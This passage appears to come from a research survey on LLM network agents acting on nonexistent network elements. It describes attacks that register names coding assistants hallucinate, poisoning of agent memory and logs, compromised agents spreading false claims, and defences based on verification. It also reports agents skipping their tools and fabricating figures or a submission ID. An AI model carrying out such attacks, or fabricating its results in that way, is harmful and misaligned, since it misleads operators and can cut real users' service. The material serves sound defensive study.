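Spira and colleagues first targeted coding assistants that download software projects from GitHub, a public site where each project's address combines the owner's name with the project's name. Users often give only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner's. The researchers asked six models for the download commands of 15 projects, 100 times each. The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers about five well-known older projects and in 92.4% of answers about ten popular projects from 2025. Most of the newer projects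 probably appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

An attacker can use a model's wrong guess only if the guessed name is available and the guess is predictable. In 27% of the answers about newer projects, the model named an owner that did not exist, and anyone could have registered that name. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and newer project, one address made up more than half the answers, and models from different companies sometimes made the same guess.

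The researchers then registered one such name and tested six coding assistants on their own machines. In 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of attack, the assistant invented the address and then executed the attacker's instructions. The rates were higher, 40% to 100%, for personal assistants that install add-ons from a public marketplace. In a separate test of 14 add-ons, the assistant chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts, often because it had dropped a word or used the displayed title instead of the official identifier.

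In experiments with one coding assistant, 93.4% of the addresses it produced were correct when it had searched the web first, compared with 0.9% when it had not. But it skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Spira and colleagues recommend that the software force a search before every download, and that platforms reserve names that models are likely to invent. Vendors disagreed about who was responsible. GitHub replied that the risk came from the models and assistants and was not a vulnerability in its site, while the add-on marketplace said it was considering reserved names and stricter installation checks.

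Looking up a hallucinated name returns nothing, which exposes the model's mistake, until an attacker registers the name and the lookup succeeds. Because a successful lookup doesn't show that the name is correct, the agent has to check whether it found what the user meant and who controls it. A search helps because it can lead the agent to the original project.

#### Which network names could an outsider claim?

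The public cannot register most names of network elements. An outsider cannot create NORTH-4 in an operator's cell inventory, however reliably models guess that name, because only the operator's staff and software assign cell names. The same goes for core routers, transport links and slices. If a model invents such a name, it will normally stay unclaimed.

Agents also use names from outside the inventory. Anyone can register an unregistered internet domain, so an agent that invents the address of a supplier's update server might contact a server an attacker has set up. Software packages, agent tools and add-ons carry the same risk if they come from an open marketplace. Mayhoub and colleagues describe open radio networks as following an app-store model. Whether an attacker could claim an invented xApp or rApp name would depend on how strictly the store or the operator checks publishers.

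Anyone within radio range can set up a Wi-Fi network under any name, and a laptop can announce itself to an office network under the name that a missing router ought to have. With suitable radio equipment, an attacker could also transmit a signal that phones report as an extra cell. These actions don't add entries to a carefully controlled inventory. But if a discovery tool adds whatever it detects, the attacker can get an entry without editing the inventory directly, much as the compromised computers did in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

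An attacker can plant a real device or signal that the agent mistakes for a nonexistent element, such as a router it believes the operator owns and manages. An inventory that records only names cannot distinguish the two, so it also needs to record who installed each element and how the operator verified it.

### Comparing the channels

The channels differ in how much access an attacker needs, how long the false information lasts and how well researchers have tested them.

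| Channel | Access needed | How long it lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's topology map | A compromised computer, switch, application or second controller | While the attacker keeps interfering with discovery, or until someone removes the planted rules | Strong for ordinary controllers since 2015, but not tested with language-model agents |
| Outsiders' text in logs | Use of a public service | While the entry is among those the agent reads | Strong for false causes in cloud systems, but not for false elements |
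| False reports from devices or applications | Control of the device or application | While the attacker keeps control | Plausible, but the network studies here give no success rates for agents |
| Retrieved documents | Ability to publish or edit something the operator collects | Until someone removes the document | Weak, because the main study simulated the model |
| Agent memory | Text that the agent reads once | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry | Strong for personal assistants, but not tested on network agents |
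| Claimed names | Ability to register a name | Until the platform removes it | Strong for software downloads and add-ons, but only indirect for networks |

The channels that are easiest for an attacker to reach are generally the least authoritative sources on what a network contains. An attacker usually needs a foothold inside the network to change the controller's map or the inventory. Planting a false element is therefore harder than one might infer from the 90% success rate for false causes.

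Automation can remove some of this protection. If a discovery tool writes to the inventory without review, a compromised computer may be able to create an official entry. If an agent makes a note of what it reads in a log and later treats the note as fact, an outsider's claim can gain authority without further action by the attacker. An operator can reduce both risks by keeping each piece of information labeled with its origin and by not trusting a claim more just because software has copied it.

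## What wrong decisions follow, and can the false belief spread?

An agent that believes in a nonexistent network element can issue commands that fail visibly or silently. If it tells a controller to restart a cell that does not exist, the controller normally returns an error. Most of the harm comes from silent failures, such as when the agent switches off a real cell because it expects a nonexistent one to carry the traffic. The controller carries out the command, the cell confirms that it is off, and every log entry looks normal.

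A visible failure helps only if the agent, or the software around it, responds to a "no such element" error by reconsidering the whole plan. An agent that already believes the cell exists may mistake the error for a sign of a crash, as it might an unanswered connectivity test. It may then try again or pursue the same goal through a real element.

### Five decisions that can go wrong

The same false belief can cause either kind of failure in most tasks that operators want to give agents. The cases below follow from how the commands work, not from experiments.

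| Decision | Command to the nonexistent element | Command to a real element |
|---|---|---|
| Handover (moving a phone's connection to another cell) | Move phones to cell D. They find no signal to join, and the attempts fail. | Reduce the power of a busy cell because D should cover its edge. Phones at the edge lose service. |
| Energy saving | Wake cell D. The controller reports an error. | Switch off real cells whose traffic D should carry. The remaining cells are overloaded. |
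| Maintenance | Send traffic over the backup link. The controller cannot set up the route. | Shut down the main link because the backup should take over. The site goes offline. |
| Quarantine (isolating a device that may be under an attacker's control) | Isolate the router. Nothing responds. | Block the real port that the router supposedly uses. The users behind that port lose their connection. |
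| Repair dispatch | Send an engineer to the router. The engineer finds nothing there. | Close other tickets as symptoms of the router's supposed fault. The real fault continues. |

The order of the steps can determine whether the agent sees an error before it shuts down a working link. In the maintenance case, a careful agent first tries to move the traffic to the nonexistent backup link, and the move fails while the main link is still up. If the agent instead relies on the network to switch over automatically, it shuts down the main link straight away, without an error to warn it beforehand.

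A false report of spare capacity is probably more dangerous than a false report of a fault. If an agent believes that a nonexistent router is broken, someone may investigate and discover that it isn't there. But an agent that believes in a healthy cell with plenty of spare capacity may never send it a command, and only rely on it when changing something else. FaulT-Bench and similar tests, however, have concentrated on faults.

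### Three real cells and one that does not exist

A hypothetical example shows how large a silent failure can be. Cells A, B and C cover the same area. Each can carry 100 units of traffic, and together they are carrying 180. An energy-saving agent believes that a fourth cell, D, is running nearby and can carry another 100.

The agent looks for cells to switch off. It calculates that A and D can carry 200 units between them, which is enough for the 180 units of traffic, so it switches off B and C. Both commands succeed. But D doesn't exist, so only A is left, and it can carry 100 units. The other 80 units, or 44% of the traffic, go unserved. With a correct picture of the network, the agent could still have switched off one cell and served all the traffic.

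The size of the error has a simple limit. Let $L$ be the traffic, $C$ the real capacity that stays on, and $p$ the capacity that the agent wrongly attributes to D. The agent accepts a plan if $L \le C + p$, so the unserved traffic $U$ satisfies

$$U = \max(0,\, L - C) \le p.$$

Here $p$ is 100, and the 20 units of planned spare capacity reduce the loss to 80. A larger claim about D could justify switching off more real cells.

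The example simplifies a real network by assuming that any cell can serve any phone and that no cell outside the group can help. In practice, an overloaded cell would slow most users down and drop some, so not all of the 44% would lose service outright.

The harm may also be delayed. If the agent makes the change at night, when traffic is only 90 units, cell A carries all of it and nothing looks wrong. The shortage begins in the morning, when traffic passes 100. By then the agent may have recorded the change as a success, and an engineer has less reason to connect it with the complaints.

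A common planning rule, which requires enough capacity to remain if any one cell fails, would have prevented the loss. The agent would have had to plan for the failure of D, so it would have kept two real cells on, and their 200 units would have been enough. But the rule allows for only one missing cell, so an agent that believed in two nonexistent cells could still cause a shortage.

### False reports from a real cell

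Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, measured a similar silent failure in a conventional control application that uses no language model. They connected a simulated mobile network of six cells and 50 moving users to real controller software for open radio access networks. The application steers traffic by finding users with poor service, predicting the quality each neighbouring cell would give them, and moving them if a neighbour looks better. Its predictions depend on figures the cells report about themselves.

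The attacker in this study is a company that runs one cell in a network shared by several operators and earns money for each user it serves. It reports false figures so that the application overestimates its cell's quality. The cell's average load rose from 4.27 users to 10.61, while one neighbouring cell's fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells reported false figures, the same neighbour's average fell to 7.23. Every handover moved a real user to a real cell, so no error exposed the false reports.

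This is good evidence that a false report can lead a controller to issue valid but harmful commands. It is only indirect evidence about nonexistent elements, because the cell existed and the false belief was about its quality. A nonexistent cell could not have accepted any users. The study also counted users but did not measure how much their service suffered.

Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector that learns how each cell's reports normally fit with those of the rest of the network. It classified 99.2% of test samples correctly, compared with 91.7% for a version that examined each cell alone. The idea could extend to a nonexistent cell such as D, because a working cell changes its neighbours' load and the signals that phones measure, and D would change neither. However, the test used the attack that the detector was designed to catch, and the attacker did not try to evade detection.

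Neither this study nor the research on network agents reports a case of an agent in a live network acting on a nonexistent element. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such case has occurred. A silent failure leaves a log full of valid commands, so engineers could easily blame the resulting outage on a poor traffic forecast, and operators have little reason to publish the details.

### When one agent's conclusion becomes another's evidence

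In a system with several agents, one agent can form a false belief and another can act on it. Chergui and colleagues give a hypothetical example that involves no false data. A cell fails, and a huge number of devices try to join a neighbouring cell at once. Their requests clog the channels that the neighbour uses to set up connections, so it can no longer schedule data for its existing users. The share of its data capacity in use drops below 2%.

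An agent that has learned from ordinary traffic sees this low figure and reports that the cell is idle. An energy-saving agent, which switches off idle equipment, then turns off one of the frequency bands the cell is using, and temporary congestion becomes an outage. The measurement was accurate and the message followed the protocol, but the reporting agent misinterpreted the measurement, and the energy-saving agent had no way to question that interpretation.

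A false belief in a nonexistent cell, D, could spread the same way. A customer's ticket mentions D, a planning agent includes D in its capacity forecast, and an energy-saving agent reads the forecast. The forecast comes from a trusted agent and doesn't show that D came from a customer.

The claim can also return by several routes. The energy-saving agent might find D in the forecast, in a shared memory and in a message from another agent. These look like three sources, but all of them may trace back to the same ticket. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the deliberate version of this "manufactured consensus", in which a group of agents repeats a claim so that it seems to have independent support.

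An example with invented numbers shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose that each report of D is $r$ times as likely if D exists as if it does not. Then $n$ independent reports multiply the odds that D exists by $r^n$, whereas $n$ copies of one report multiply them only by $r$. Take $r = 10$, three reports, and an initial probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99). Three independent reports raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Three copies raise them to only 10 to 99, or about 9%. A language model does not explicitly calculate these odds, but it still has to work out how many independent sources it has, and a summary often leaves that out.

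### Do groups of agents correct false claims or spread them?

Two studies from June 2026 tracked false statements among agents that answered general-knowledge questions. One found that errors shrank as answers passed from agent to agent, and the other found that they grew.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims, compared them with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

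In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the final one. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims changed from false to correct, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed false, and 7.3% became worse. The agents also removed some true statements, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 wrote every opening answer in the main experiment, and that Llama 3 70B wrote every final answer in the three-agent chains. If Llama makes fewer false claims, the score would fall even without any correction. A separate comparison of model orders suggests that some correction occurred, because chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, below the 0.417 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it answered first.

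These results do not cover attacks. Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains with deliberately inserted errors but give no separate results for them, and they acknowledge that they did not account for hostile inputs.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) included attackers in its experiment. Six agents built on three different models answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. In each round, an agent could read its neighbours' previous answers before answering again. The attacker controlled one agent, controlled two agents that made matching false claims, or biased the program that checked claims.

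| Condition | False claims inserted | Share of claims that were false, round 1 | Share of claims that were false, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Two compromised agents | 2,185 | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| One compromised agent | 2,720 | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Biased checker | 3,140 | 8.9% | 16.4% |

False claims became more common in all three attacks. The damage rises with the number of false claims inserted, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference between attacks comes from their type rather than their size. It therefore isn't enough to conclude that a biased checker is the worst of them, as the paper does, or that two compromised agents do less damage than one.

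The share of false claims also depended on how the agents were connected. Under attack and without a defence, 9.1% of claims were false when the agents formed a ring, 12.6% when every agent could read every other, and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents served as hubs. NGMN's fault-handling design also has a hub, an agent that oversees the others. A false belief in that agent could reach every domain, although it is also well placed to notice when two domains disagree.

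Jamshidi summarises the spread with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ adopts a claim from agent $j$, and there are $N$ agents, then

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{ij}.$$

$R$ is the estimated number of further adoptions each false claim causes. False claims tend to multiply when $R$ is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. The estimate was 1.08 without a defence and 0.81 with one.

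The defence gives less weight to agents with a record of false claims, checks claims against outside evidence, and temporarily excludes the least reliable agents. Together, these measures cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Checking claims was the most effective single measure, cutting the share to 8.9% on its own. But when 30% of the checker's verdicts were wrong, the share was 11.9% even with the full defence. A poisoned inventory could have a similar effect in a network.

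The exact figures call for some caution because several of the paper's tables give different figures for what seems to be the same condition. For example, the final share of false claims with a biased checker is 16.4% in some tables and 14.5% in another. The results also don't show that a group is worse than a single agent, since one agent working alone made false claims 13.1% of the time, slightly more than the undefended group.

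The two studies score errors differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Their opposite trends may reflect the attackers, the repeated rounds, or both. Both studies are also limited as evidence about network agents, because a model's training can help it correct a false statement about photosynthesis but not one about cell D. Network agents would therefore probably correct one another less often than these agents did, unless at least one checked a source that the false claim had not reached.

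### A false conclusion from true statements

Checking each claim separately can fail even when the checker makes no mistakes. In *Lying with Truths* (ACL 2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues misled agents using only true statements. They took the false conclusions from real Twitter rumours about six news events, including the Germanwings plane crash. Attacking models selected and arranged true fragments so that a reader would infer a false connection between them. Fake accounts in a simulated social network then posted the fragments, and other models, acting as neutral analysts, had to explain what had happened.

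The analysts accepted the false conclusion in 74.4% of cases on average across eight proprietary models, and in 70.6% across six open ones. The proprietary models ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may therefore be harder to mislead, although 42.4% is still a high rate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points in two models tested on one of the events.

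Hu and colleagues then used the analysts' reports to reach a final decision, either by majority vote or through a judging model that also had access to the original posts. The final decision still matched the false conclusion more than 60% of the time. The analysts' agreement added very little evidence because, although they had worked separately, they had all read the same selection of posts.

The analysts could not investigate anything, and the rumours concerned news events, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a network agent would believe in a nonexistent cell. The method might still get around some defences. A planning application for a mast, a supplier's delivery notice and complaints about poor coverage might all be genuine, and together they might suggest that cell D is already in service. A checker that examined only the individual statements would find nothing wrong.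 It would also have to check the conclusion that D is in service now.

### Judging the sender and recording the reason

If agreement is a poor guide, a receiving agent needs another way to decide how far to trust a message. Chergui and colleagues propose that it treat the message as evidence about the sender's reasoning, and only indirectly as evidence about the network. The receiver estimates what an agent with access to the sender's data ought to have concluded, then compares this with what the sender reported. The weight that receiver $i$ gives to sender $j$ is

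$$w_{ij} = 1 - e^{-\eta\gamma_{ij}}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \frac{S_j}{N_{ij} + \epsilon}.$$

$S_j$ is the certainty the sender expresses, and $N_{ij}$ is the gap between the actual report and the expected one. The constant $\eta$ sets the scale, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A confident report gets a weight near 1 if it fits the sender's data and a much lower weight if it doesn't.

The gap also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Treating a congested cell as idle has a harm score of 1, the maximum, while treating an idle cell as congested scores 0.15. If the reporting agent in the earlier example could see the flood of connection requests as well as the low data use, the receiver would not expect a confident report of an idle cell and would give such a report little weight.

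In a test with small telecom language models, this method singled out a hallucinating agent even though three of its four neighbours agreed with it. A simpler rule, based only on how far a message diverged, ranked every wrong agent above the right one.

The method seems best suited to beliefs that the sender invented or misread. It would be weaker against forged evidence, because a report of D based on a poisoned inventory is what the receiver would expect, so it gets a high weight. The formula also gives more weight to reports stated with certainty, which a compromised agent can fake. Chergui and colleagues would counter this with a long-term reputation score that favours agents whose stated certainty matches their record, but an agent could build a good record before sending a false report.

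Li and colleagues suggest recording why each belief changed. Their system stores a belief as

$$b = (v, u, e, s, r),$$

where $v$ is the strength of the belief, $u$ its uncertainty, $e$ a trail back to the evidence, $s$ the reliability of the source, and $r$ a measure of how easily manipulation could change the belief. Software outside the model blocks a large change that has little evidence behind it. When several agents agree, the software also considers whether their sources are independent and whether the agents may be coordinating, and it reduces the influence of their agreement if the answers are unfavourable.

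For cell D, such records could show that the forecast, the memory entry and the other agent's message all came from one ticket. The system could then count them as one report, as in the 9% calculation above. This works only if each agent passes on the record of its evidence with its conclusion.

Two early tests of a prototype were encouraging, but neither involved agents repeating one another's claims. The prototype reduced the share of unsafe results from 67.92% to 8.19% in 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images, and wrongly blocked 1.00% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, it reduced the rate at which agents selected the attacker's tool from 6.50% to zero. In the case of cell D, even a complete record could only trace the belief back to a customer's ticket, not show whether the ticket was true.

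## Can checking against the real state of the network prevent it?

Checking an agent's plan against the real network can stop most commands that depend on nonexistent elements, if software runs the check every time and the attacker has not compromised the sources it uses. Tracing a claim about cell D to a customer's ticket shows where the claim came from, but not whether D exists. State grounding requires current, trusted evidence for every element a plan depends on. There appears to be no published test of the whole procedure against an attacker, so the evidence comes from tests of its parts, some on computer networks and some on power grids.

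### The procedure

Software outside the model can apply these rules to each plan:

```
CHECK(steps, reporter)
  for each element the steps name or rely on:
      matches = inventory records with that name, type and site
      if there are no matches:                REJECT
      if there are two or more matches:       ASK which one
      if its status is not "in service":      REJECT
      if the record is too old for its type:  REFRESH it or ESCALATE
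      reading = live data the reporter cannot write to
      if there is no reading:                 ESCALATE
      if the reading contradicts the steps:   REJECT
  PASS

ACT(plan, reporter)
  for each command in the plan:
      if CHECK(remaining steps, reporter) passes:  send the command
      otherwise:                                   stop
```

The software runs CHECK once when the agent proposes the plan, and ACT repeats the check just before each command. REJECT blocks the plan, ASK sends the requester a question, and ESCALATE leaves the decision to an engineer.

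The words "or rely on" matter because the harmful command often names only real elements. At the branch office with one router and two links, link 1 is dropping packets, and a ticket asks the agent to shut it down and let the backup link take over. The site has no backup link, but the command "shut down link 1" doesn't mention one. The software can find the problem only if the agent has to declare which link will carry the traffic afterwards. With that declaration, the check goes as follows (the ages are invented).

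| Element | Inventory | Age of record | Live reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch router | One match, in service | 2 hours | Answers the controller | Pass |
| Link 1 | One match, in service | 2 hours | Up at both ends, losing packets | Pass |
| Backup link | No match | None | Not attempted | Reject |

The plan stops while link 1 is still carrying some traffic. The missing record doesn't prove that the backup link is absent, because a technician may have installed it yesterday. A useful follow-up is to have the branch router list its ports and their neighbours. If a third port has an active connection, the inventory is probably out of date and an engineer should look. If only two ports are in use, the site almost certainly has no working backup. Unlike a connectivity test of the backup link, this check is informative either way, because the branch router exists.

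The final check is necessary because the network can change while the agent is working, which is known in security as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents that handled messages, travel, banking and office files. In 56 of 66 tasks, something the agent had read could change before the agent acted on it. Combining the check and the action into one tool call cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks. On a network where an engineer approves changes, the gap could be hours, so a check made only during planning may be of little use by the time the command is sent.

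### Confirming a link from several measurements

A single device may report false data, so it is safer to combine live readings from several sources. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *CrossCheck*, describe a system that does this for a cloud provider's wide area network, without a language model. They reviewed five years of major outages and found that incorrect inputs to the network's controller had caused more than a third of them. In one case, software assembled the topology before all the routers had replied, and left out about a third of the available capacity. The operator's existing checks accepted the topology because it wasn't empty and every region had some capacity. Errors like this hide real elements instead of adding false ones, but comparing the topology with live measurements can reveal both kinds of error.

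For a link between routers X and Y, CrossCheck uses five signals. Two are the physical state of the port at each end, for example whether it detects light from the fibre. Another two record whether each router is receiving the other's regular "heartbeat" messages. The fifth is whether the link carries traffic, which CrossCheck estimates from counters across the network, using the fact that the traffic entering a router should roughly equal the traffic leaving it. If each signal $v_i$ is 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", CrossCheck treats the link as up when

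$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5 \ge 3.$$

The vote identified every incorrect topology in the provider's outage log. Krentsel and colleagues also ran the whole system for four weeks on live data, without letting it control anything. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known bad input, in which a bug had doubled the reported traffic demand. A check took about 10 seconds, fast enough for a controller that makes decisions every few minutes.

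An invented backup link should get no votes. A compromised router at one end directly controls only two of the five signals, so it could not win the vote alone. But Krentsel and colleagues designed CrossCheck to catch bugs, not attackers. A false link like those Hong and colleagues created, in which a hidden computer relays messages between two switches, might win all five votes, because both ports are active and the computer can forward heartbeats and traffic. To catch such a link, an operator needs a separate record of the links its engineers installed.

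### Does verified data make a model more accurate?

The clearest result comes from power grids. *PS-HalluBench* tested ten models without tools on 200 questions. On 40 questions about how a grid is connected, GPT-5.4 answered 28 correctly without a verified list of connections and 39 with one. With the list, 11 wrong answers became correct, no correct answers became wrong, and the median response time fell from 10.4 seconds to 2.5.

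Most of the gain came from the model no longer relying on memory. Thirty of the questions concerned standard test grids that the model had to recall, and its score on these rose from 19 to 29. The other ten questions already included the connections, and its score on them rose only from 9 to 10. A network agent can't recall an operator's private topology at all, so it needs verified data even more. But a real inventory is much larger than a test grid, and the agent would first have to find the right part of it.

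The experiment with verified data did not include questions with false premises or missing information. Without verified data, the ten models together correctly answered 54.7% of the questions with invalid premises and 57.5% of the questions with valid premises. One question describes a power line failure and an unreliable report that part of the grid is now isolated, then asks how much generation that part needs. The model has to work out from the remaining lines whether the report is true. The report is a lot like a false trouble ticket, though a wrong answer could also come from a calculation error.

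The models were right on 41.4% of unanswerable questions, where they should have declined to answer, compared with 77.9% of answerable ones. GPT-5.4 did much better than the average, with 35 of 40 correct in both the false-premise and the abstention category. It still got one in eight wrong, which is too many for an operator to rely on the model alone to reject a nonexistent link.

The form in which a model receives the data also matters. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4o that configures a data-centre network. Without retrieved network state, it hallucinated significantly on every request. When it had the relevant configuration files and a syntax checker, 46.15% of its configurations were correct. This rose to 76.92% when the agent first described the retrieved state in plain language. The test was probably small, since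 the published percentages fit 39 attempts.

#### NetInspector's rule

*NetInspector* applies a similar idea to requests for new network policies. The system must decide whether a request, such as giving one group access to a server, conflicts with an existing security policy. The model can look up the members of a group, the path between two devices, or the bandwidth limits that apply to them. Software accepts a verdict only after the model has retrieved at least one of these facts, and sends any malformed output back for another lookup.

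The benchmark has 2,224 synthetic cases, of which 437 contain a conflict. NetInspector missed about 3% of the conflicts, while three earlier systems missed 35% to 48%. The results for individual models vary more. The table compares a simple prompt with the full system.

| Model | Missed conflicts, simple prompt | Missed conflicts, full system | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, full system |
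|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 66 | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

Even the best of these results, 19 misses out of 437 (4.3%), is slightly above the headline figure. With the full system, Gemini missed more conflicts but raised hundreds fewer false alarms, while both GPT models raised more false alarms than before. Grounding helped every model overall, but some still missed over 15% of conflicts.

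An intermediate version gave the models the raw network state and guidance on how to reason, but no lookup tools. With this version, Claude Haiku missed 23 conflicts, almost as few as with the full system, but raised 144 false alarms. This result, like the data-centre experiment, suggests that a model does better with a short answer to a specific question than with a large amount of raw data.

NetInspector's rule is weaker than the procedure above because it requires only one observation in total, while the procedure requires one for each element. An agent could look up the branch router, satisfy the rule and never check the backup link. The system also saves time by skipping every existing policy that shares no named entity with the request. A request about an invented link may share none, so it could appear safe because no policies are left to conflict with it, unless a lookup tool rejects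 the name. The benchmark tests for conflicts between policies and does not report how often requests about invented elements would appear safe.

### When the model skips the check

An agent that has a lookup tool may not use it. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes an agent that assesses whether a power grid can take a new generator or a large new consumer at a particular bus (connection point). During development, someone asked how much load one bus could accept. The model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without running the simulation that would have given the real limit of 3.9 MW.

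Shamseldein responded with three layers of defence. The first is an instruction never to state such figures unless they come from a tool. The second is a program that detects questions about capacity and runs the simulation itself, so the model cannot guess. The third scans the finished reply for figures and adds a warning if the agent ran no suitable tool. The model can bypass every layer except the forced simulation, which covers only capacity questions. The scanner matches fixed patterns, such as a number followed by "MW", and can miss figures worded differently.

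The experiments don't show how much these layers help. With both the forced simulation and the scanner switched off, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered eight capacity questions, ran the simulation every time, and invented nothing. The 127 MW answer is good evidence that a model can skip its tool, but this test was too small or too easy to measure how often that happens.

Another Grid-Mind test used five requests that left out the bus number. The agent should have asked for it, but at first never did. After Shamseldein changed the software to ask automatically for missing details, it did so in all five cases. This fix is simple and effective, but an omitted bus is easier to detect than a false one, since the software only has to notice an empty field. Requests naming an invalid bus were in a separate group of four unusual cases, which also included zero power and a huge load. The agent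 chose the right action in two of the four, but there is no separate result for the invalid bus.

Other agents have failed in similar ways. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and made up stocks of emergency supplies, including 1,200 units of bottled water, along with the ID of a submission it never made. In another case, the same model ran a tool that checked only timestamps and treated the evidence as fully verified, though it had a problem with locations. A network agent could make the same mistake by checking that a link's name has the right format and concluding that the link exists.

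A lookup can also fail or return bad data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs of file, database and web tasks. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a confident false answer, often because the agent had accepted faulty data without retrying. A monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' actual output and told it to correct mistakes, without blocking it, reduced such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. For commands that change a network, blocking the agent seems safer than instructing it. If the inventory doesn't respond, the software should treat the element as unconfirmed and hold the command.

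Checking against the real state of the network is easier if the check sits between the agent and the controller. The register check in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* works this way for tool names. It needs no access to the model's internals, so an operator could change models without rebuilding it.

### Leaving the reasoning to a solver

A stricter approach takes most of the reasoning away from the language model. Hè and Apostolaki (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, argue that models make too many errors over long chains of reasoning but are good at translating between formats. They should therefore translate a network's records into a formal model, a set of logical facts and rules, and leave a solver to work out what follows. A solver is a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules of logic. It answers yes to a question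 $q$ only if

$$F \cup R \models q,$$

meaning that $q$ must be true whenever the facts $F$ and rules $R$ are true.

In the branch office, $F$ would include the router and links 1 and 2, and $R$ would describe how routers forward traffic. An engineer or agent could then ask which routes remain if link 1 goes down. The solver would find only the route over link 2, because the backup appears in the ticket but not in $F$. The result would be the same even if the agent's plan never mentioned the backup. This addresses the main weakness of extracting names from a plan, that the plan may not state everything it relies on.

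The translation can be wrong, so Hè and Apostolaki's system, TypoNet, tests it. One language-model component proposes rules, and another component looks for evidence that contradicts them, such as a recorded measurement in which a supposedly reachable device was unreachable. On an emulated network of 515 devices, this produced 128 rules in three hours for $18.60. The rules matched 97.4% of network behaviour that the system had not used to build them, compared with 41% without the search for contradictions. The search also caught 48 of 50 deliberately wrong rules. On a second network more than twice as large, 118 of the 128 rules worked unchanged.

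TypoNet also made troubleshooting agents more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 score for locating faults rose from 0.672 to 0.757. On healthy networks, the strongest agents without TypoNet reported a fault almost every time. TypoNet cut their false-alarm rate by a factor of two to three, but they still reported faults on perhaps a third to a half of healthy networks. The solver can derive correct answers, but the agent still chooses what to ask and how to interpret the result.

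The main objection to this approach is that a valid proof can reach a false conclusion if the facts it relies on are wrong. If someone adds a nonexistent backup link to the inventory, the solver will prove that traffic can use it. Hè and Apostolaki warn that an out-of-date formal model is worse than none, because it can certify something that is no longer true, and that a model of a busy network can go out of date within hours. TypoNet also leaves out many supplier-specific features, which cause over 30% of production failures, and does not yet use numerical measurements of congestion. For the branch office, it could show that link 2 still connects the site, but not whether link 2 has enough capacity for all the traffic.

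*Toward Agentic Optical Networks* takes a less strict view and would let agents interpret requests and coordinate work while conventional programs do the calculations. It recommends checking decisions against the state of the network before carrying them out. In its demonstration, an agent rereads the network's state after each change, but no experiment involves a nonexistent device.

### Building a record when discovery fails

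All these methods need a trustworthy list of what exists, and some organisations can't produce one automatically. B.O.D.Y., the system Marques and colleagues built for a Brazilian university's camera network, addresses this problem. The cameras connect through switches that belong to different teams, many of which don't allow the usual discovery software. Some cameras also connect through cheap switches that no management system can detect.

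B.O.D.Y. logs in to the accessible switches with an ordinary account and reads which hardware addresses appear on each port, whether the port supplies power, and what any neighbouring switch announces about itself. A port that powers one device is probably connected to a camera, while several addresses behind one powered port suggest a hidden switch. The system then looks up each address in the university's records to find the device's name and location. If it still can't identify a device, it marks the device as unresolved on the map and gives a technician the switch and port to inspect.

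The system identified 530 of 541 devices across five campuses. It displays the rest as unknown instead of guessing, which is more useful for state grounding than the number it identified. An agent that reads the map can tell a confirmed camera from an unidentified device, which it could not do from a simple list of names.

B.O.D.Y. counts some devices as identified from stored records even when their part of the network is currently unreachable, so an identified device may not be present today. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The main results give 11 unidentified devices, but the discussion of limitations gives 33 addresses missing from the records, including 20 cameras. Preparing the data took about 60 hours of interviews, renaming and corrections, and three campus segments were still missing from the map. Marques and colleagues argue that a map like this eliminates confident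 conclusions that don't match the physical network. That expectation is reasonable, but they did not test a language model with the map.

### Names and elements that change

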